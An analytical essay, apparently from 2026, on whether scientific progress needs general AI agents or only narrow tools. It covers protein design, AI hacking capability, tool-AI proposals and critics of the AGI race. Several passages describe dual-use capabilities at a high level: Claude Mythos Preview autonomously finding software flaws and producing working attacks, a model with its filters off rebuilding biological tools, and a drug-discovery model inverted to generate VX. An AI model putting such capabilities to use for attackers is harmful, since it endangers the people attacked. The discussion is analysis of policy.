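AI companies have committed to building general agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to demand from users and excitement among investors. Whether science needs such systems is a separate question, and some useful evidence on it appeared in 2026.

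On 24 November OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, a study in which its general-purpose models design protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the detailed results in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). In the first laboratory round, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to bind to them. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and helped select candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, including at least one for each target.

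RFdiffusion, a narrow model for designing proteins, had achieved 19% in its original paper. The two experiments weren't directly comparable, but they don't suggest that the general model was better at this task, which it needed narrow models to complete. It did better at revising existing proteins. When the GPT-6 models redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, 128 of 182 new versions (70%) bound. On a computer benchmark for designing proteins that contain a given structural feature, OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

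So a general model had roughly caught up with a good specialist, even though its developers never set out to copy that specialist. Anthropic's result for Mythos 5.1, in which nearly half the designs worked, suggests that general models may already be ahead on some targets. General models can also rebuild specialist ones. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that an earlier OpenAI model, with OpenAI's content filters off, excelled at rebuilding published biological AI tools and running protein-design workflows. A government that restricted access to a dangerous narrow model would therefore also have to consider general agents that could make another one.

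Hacking provides the clearest evidence that general progress brings dangerous skills with it. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described putting the model in an isolated environment with a program and its source code, then asking it in about a paragraph to find a security flaw. The model read the code, identified a possible flaw, ran the program to check, and tried again. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw.

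They had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks in the same experiment. The UK's AI Security Institute also found in its own tests that Mythos Preview improved on previous models, as reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

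Anthropic says of the model's hacking skills, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." Carlini and colleagues attribute them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and add that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. The large amounts of code and text used in training would have included a good deal about security, but the model gained these skills without anyone making hacking a training goal.

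Hacking is harder to separate from useful abilities than knowledge of viral proteins, where withholding the data worked fairly well for Maiwald and colleagues. Finding a flaw in a program requires reading code carefully, forming a hypothesis and testing it, and a developer can't withhold those abilities from a model that is supposed to do science on a computer. Safeguards can still block hacking requests, as they do on Fable 5, but developers mostly can't avoid teaching the skill.

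### What tools can still do

In a 2023 reply to Gwern, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argued that AI agents get their intelligence mainly from training to predict text, though he didn't deny that agents are useful or that people will build them. Developers need trillions of examples to train a very large model, and they can't collect that many by having the model act and waiting for the results, so they train it to predict existing text. Barak called the resulting large predictor an "intelligence forklift". For a system like GPT-3.5, he estimated that this stage accounted for 99.9% of the computation. A small amount of further training then makes the model a chatbot or an agent.

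The estimate is probably out of date, because developers now put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from the outcome. The broader point still counts against Gwern's claim that tools must be less intelligent, since a predictor that takes no actions can know a great deal. Relying on such predictors is less comforting as a safety plan, because if a predictor needs only a small addition to become an agent, anyone who has the predictor can easily make one.

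Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, wants to design AI without agency from the start. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer. Neither would have goals in the world. Scientists could ask it which hypotheses fit their results. Developers could use it as a guard on an agent, having it estimate the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high.

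The second use is a partial concession to the critics, because it assumes that agents will exist and need guarding. The proposal is also still a research plan, so nobody can yet show that a system built this way would keep up with agents at science. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the proposal.

AlphaFold disproves any claim that AI must be general and autonomous to matter to science. Google DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out in the laboratory over several decades, and it then predicted more than 200 million. Researchers all over the world use these predictions, although AlphaFold never chose an experiment or ordered a chemical. Its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

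It is less certain whether there can be many more AlphaFolds. AlphaFold had a well-defined problem and a large archive of reliable answers, and most of biology has neither. Amodei calls it a "proof of principle" but notes that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain. Producing the data for the next one would mostly require the slow laboratory work that agents are supposed to take over. Narrow tools can deliver important parts of the promised science, but there is little evidence that they could deliver Amodei's compressed century.

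Even if tool AI succeeded completely, it would solve only the problem of *loss of control*, in which an AI acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Someone could still use a tool with no plans of its own to do terrible things. Gwern quotes Bostrom's warning that even an oracle that worked exactly as intended would give its operator immense power. Nielsen's recipe for ruin requires only that an AI provide an answer and that someone be willing to follow it.

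Tool mode offers some protection against misuse, mainly by amateurs. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight, and in the morning they had a complete, working attack. A tool that only gave advice would have left them with work they might not have known how to do, but it would hold back an experienced attacker much less.

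## The charge that "AI for science" serves to justify the race to general AI

Critics of tool AI expect companies to build general agents because agents get more done and customers will pay for that. The companies often talk about medicine. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all raised the hope that AI will help cure cancer. A third group of critics argues that this hope serves to justify a race to AGI.

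The charge combines three claims that need different evidence. The *motive* claim is that company leaders don't mean what they say about cures. The *function* claim is that the promise of cures wins them money and permission, whatever they privately believe. The *necessity* claim is that the cures don't require general AI. A promise can be sincere and still bring in money, and general AI might be the fastest way to a cure even if every executive who said so were lying.

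### What the promise buys

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that "AI for science" serves to justify the race to general AI (AGI). In 2025 it called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. One of its examples is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate by arguing that people are bad at coordinating to stop climate change and AGI has a better chance. Promoters of AGI can leave it to the AGI to work out a solution, whereas people who promoted earlier technical fixes at least had to show how the fix would work.

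AI Now also thought that talk of AGI hid how shallow the models were, and cited a survey in which 76% of AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. Its view of the models has held up poorly, but the charge that "AI for science" serves to justify the race to general AI doesn't depend on it. If anything, a promise that is partly coming true should raise more money than an empty one.

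The critics' favourite example is Altman's statement in September 2025 that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, AI could "maybe" work out how to cure cancer. He added that the same computing power might instead give every student a personal tutor, and that since nobody would want to choose between the two, the answer was to build more. OpenAI's Stargate project had budgeted $500 billion for 10 gigawatts, and that sum would fund the US National Cancer Institute for about 70 years. Transformer, an AI news site, pointed out in August 2026 that the world's AI data centres already had about 30 gigawatts and that no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market. Most of that capacity was being used for other things, so this doesn't refute Altman, but it does suggest that capacity built in the name of cancer research may mostly go to other uses.

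The promise is also vague. Demsas (2026) found in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* that Hassabis meant tools that speed up drug discovery, while Amodei was relying on models that train better models until one can solve almost anything. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had shared a story about a man who used ChatGPT to help arrange a personalised cancer vaccine for his dog. Progress on any one of these uses of AI can make the others sound more credible.

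It is harder to show that the promise changes decisions. Tristan Harris, who hosts a podcast for the Center for Humane Technology, recalled that when technology executives met US senators to discuss AI, the hope of curing cancer seemed to outweigh any reason to slow down, though this is one person's impression. Investors have a commercial reason to pay for data centres, since customers buy chatbots and coding agents. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) describes abundant intelligence both as part of the company's mission and as its "economic engine". The promise of cures probably helps the companies more with politicians and the public than with investors, and even that help may be weakening. In August 2026 Amodei wrote that most people now find the claim that AI will cure cancer "deceptive", and that the companies' failure to deliver so far was "totally on us".

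### Whether the leaders mean it

Fewer critics make claims about the companies' motives. Griffin (2025) came close in *Our AI leaders promised us cures for diseases and even computer gods*, which called the grand promises "a plea for funding" when OpenAI and Meta launched apps for AI-generated videos. Harris suggested that a false promise was helping to make a handful of people rich and powerful. AI Now's argument does not depend on whether the companies are sincere.

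In October 2025, Altman defended OpenAI's video app, Sora, by saying that the company needed capital to build "AI that can do science". He said that almost all its research effort was going into AGI, and that it was also nice to make people smile and earn some money towards the computing bill. In an interview published as a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building*, he also argued that learning to model the world through video might matter more to AGI than people think. Both defences may be honest, but the first would excuse almost any profitable product, since all revenue can help to pay for science.

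OpenAI announced the app's closure in March 2026. A month later Kevin Weil, who ran a separate team called OpenAI for Science, left the company, and OpenAI distributed the team's work among its other research groups. OpenAI kept doing science with its main models, including the GPT-6 protein study in November, which is evidence against the cynical reading that science was expendable once money got tight. The reorganisation is consistent with OpenAI seeing science as one more thing a general model can do. It also suggests that OpenAI has little interest in pursuing cures without general AI.

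The motive claim is hardest to apply to Hassabis, because he has volunteered that AI could produce cures without the race, and someone using cures as a cover story would be unlikely to say so. He told The Guardian in 2025 that if he'd had his way, AI would have stayed in the lab for longer, and his company would have done more things like AlphaFold and "maybe cured cancer". In 2026 he told Abram, in *The hardest problem AI ever solved*, that he had wanted scientists to build AGI together, slowly, perhaps over an extra decade or two, while narrow systems produced cures and new materials. Instead, he said, ChatGPT's success locked everyone into a "ferocious commercial pressure race". He also sees benefits in the race, such as faster progress and millions of users who find a system's flaws.

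Sincerity shouldn't reassure the critics much. If someone truly believes that AGI will end cancer, that belief can motivate them to race to build it as well as excuse the race, because people die during every month of delay.

### Javorsky on what holds medicine back

Emilia Javorsky, a physician who has worked on clinical trials and co-founded start-ups, makes the fullest case for the necessity claim. She lost her father to oesophageal cancer. The five-year survival rate she found in the literature at the time was 20%, and 14 years later it was 21.9%. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) asks whether each obstacle to curing cancer is caused by a lack of intelligence and, if so, whether today's AI could already remove it.

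She thinks the main obstacles lie elsewhere. Cancer researchers have nothing like the archive of protein structures that AlphaFold learned from, and the United States has no national store of cancer genetics and scans in compatible formats. Some of the missing data would be hard for anyone to collect. As Transformer explains, measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so researchers can't follow the same tumour cells as they evolve.

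Treatments then have to work in people, and Javorsky says more than 90% of those that succeed in mice fail in people. A cancer trial may have to follow patients for five or six years. Even a drug that works can fail commercially. Companies have developed promising new antibiotics, some discovered with AI, and then struggled to bring them to market. Better chemistry wouldn't solve that problem, because doctors keep new antibiotics in reserve and sales are small.

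Javorsky directs a programme at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence and in October 2025 organised a public call to prohibit it. Her affiliation is a reason to check her figures, and some are weak. She says that medical knowledge once doubled every 50 years and now doubles every 73 days, but that cures haven't kept pace. The Center for Humane Technology, which interviewed her, traced the 73 days to a 2011 paper that gives no method. It also corrected her statement that medicine has never cured a complex chronic disease, citing hepatitis C and some leukaemias. Her claim that more knowledge has barely changed cancer mortality is also too pessimistic. The American Cancer Society reports that the US cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991.

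The main argument survives these errors, but it doesn't refute the claim that superintelligence is necessary. If data and trials are the bottleneck, superintelligence isn't *sufficient* for a quick cure, but it could still be necessary, or at least very useful, for getting through the bottleneck. Amodei expects AI to help find early signs that a drug is working, so that trials can be shorter. Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about drug development, replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a lack of intelligence is rarely what holds back progress. She and Amodei both want better early signs, but researchers have to validate them with data from human trials, which for now are as slow as before.

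So Javorsky's case rests on her alternative. She wants money for data collection modelled on UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years, and for AI that predicts toxicity, spots tumours early or makes personalised cell therapies cheaper. Some of this already works without AGI. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, Gommers and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. She concedes that mathematics and physics are different, because their rules are known and AI can make a lot of progress by reasoning from them.

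### Pierson's willingness to wait

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, carries a mutation that gives her a high risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Surgeons removed her ovaries a few weeks before she wrote *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* for The Atlantic in June 2026. Amodei mentored her when she was a student. She is certain that AI will contribute to a cure, and she doesn't accuse him of using cancer as a pretext.

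Like Javorsky, she sees many barriers besides intelligence and thinks scientists have yet to make full use of the AI they have. But her main argument is that institutions aren't ready for everything else that more powerful AI will change. She would cheer for it if cures were the only result, but as things stand, she would rather wait. Her example is the release of Fable 5, whose safeguards made it less useful for cancer research than weaker models.

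This argument is stronger than Javorsky's because it still works if general AI would cure cancer sooner. But cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, so if general AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean nearly a million more deaths. Pierson can accept the wait for herself, but accepting it for everyone else is justified only if the danger is large and the extra time would reduce it.

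### Comparing the money

Narrow models can be cheap to train. Jumper and colleagues (2021), who built AlphaFold 2, reported about 11 days of training on 128 cores of Google's AI chips. At Google's public rental price of $8 an hour for eight cores, this training would cost roughly $34,000. Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, about 3,000 times as much.

The $34,000 leaves out salaries, failed experiments and, most importantly, the data. Abram puts the cost of finding one protein structure by the old methods at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even at $100,000 each, the roughly 170,000 structures used to train AlphaFold would have cost $17 billion. This makes it harder to argue that more systems like AlphaFold could be built cheaply, but it supports Javorsky, who wants to spend the money on data.

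She compares the National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion with the $540 billion that she says private investors would spend on building superintelligence in 2026. By October, the capital spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta added up to as much as $740 billion, according to Fortune's figures. Much of that pays for ordinary cloud computing and for models people already use, so it shouldn't all be counted as spending on superintelligence. The money also wouldn't necessarily move to cancer research if the race stopped, because Congress sets the institute's budget and investors in data centres want a return. A fairer comparison is with funding for AI in the life sciences, which Transformer puts at more than $70 billion from 2020 to 2024, or about $14 billion a year. That is still a small fraction of the spending on general AI.

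### What general models have delivered

General models have become much harder to dismiss since April 2026, when Javorsky said that medical progress was coming from scientists building bespoke models on carefully chosen data, not from ChatGPT. In late 2025 Altman had told Cowen, in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, that GPT-5 offered the first "glimmer" of AI doing new science, and that the results were tiny. By the following April, as Harris noted when interviewing Javorsky for the Center for Humane Technology, AI had solved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed decades ago. In Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), an AI system correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. By November GPT-6 was designing proteins that bound to their targets.

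Javorsky expected AI to do well in mathematics, and a diagnosis or a protein that binds is still far from a cure. But the results undercut the idea that AI for science is only a justification companies give for pursuing general AI.

The critics' position is ambiguous because "narrow AI" and "the AI we already have" are different things. Pierson's students used to write code to analyse medical data. Now they describe the analysis they want in plain English, and a general-purpose model carries it out. Anyone who says that today's AI is good enough for medicine is therefore partly praising the products of the race to general AI. That is an argument for stopping at some level of general ability, which is a different proposal from building only narrow tools.

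### A disagreement among the critics

Javorsky calls the choice between cures and catastrophic risk false, because society could have specialised tools without superintelligence. She therefore believes that beneficial capabilities can be separated from dangerous ones, at least between systems. The critics of tool AI doubt that this separation would last. They can point to Hassabis, who was drawn into the race even though he had a Nobel-winning narrow system, Google's money and a long-standing wish to do more work of that kind.

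His story shows what companies do under competition, but it is little evidence of what medicine needs. Narrow tools might deliver many of the cures while general models attract most of the investment. In that case Javorsky would be right about the science, but her plan would need public money for the tools and some limit on the race, since the market wouldn't supply either.

Restricting AI to narrow tools would not solve Nielsen's problem. Toxicity prediction is one of Javorsky's leading examples of useful narrow AI. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues described taking such a system, which normally penalised toxicity when designing drugs, and setting it to reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be more toxic.
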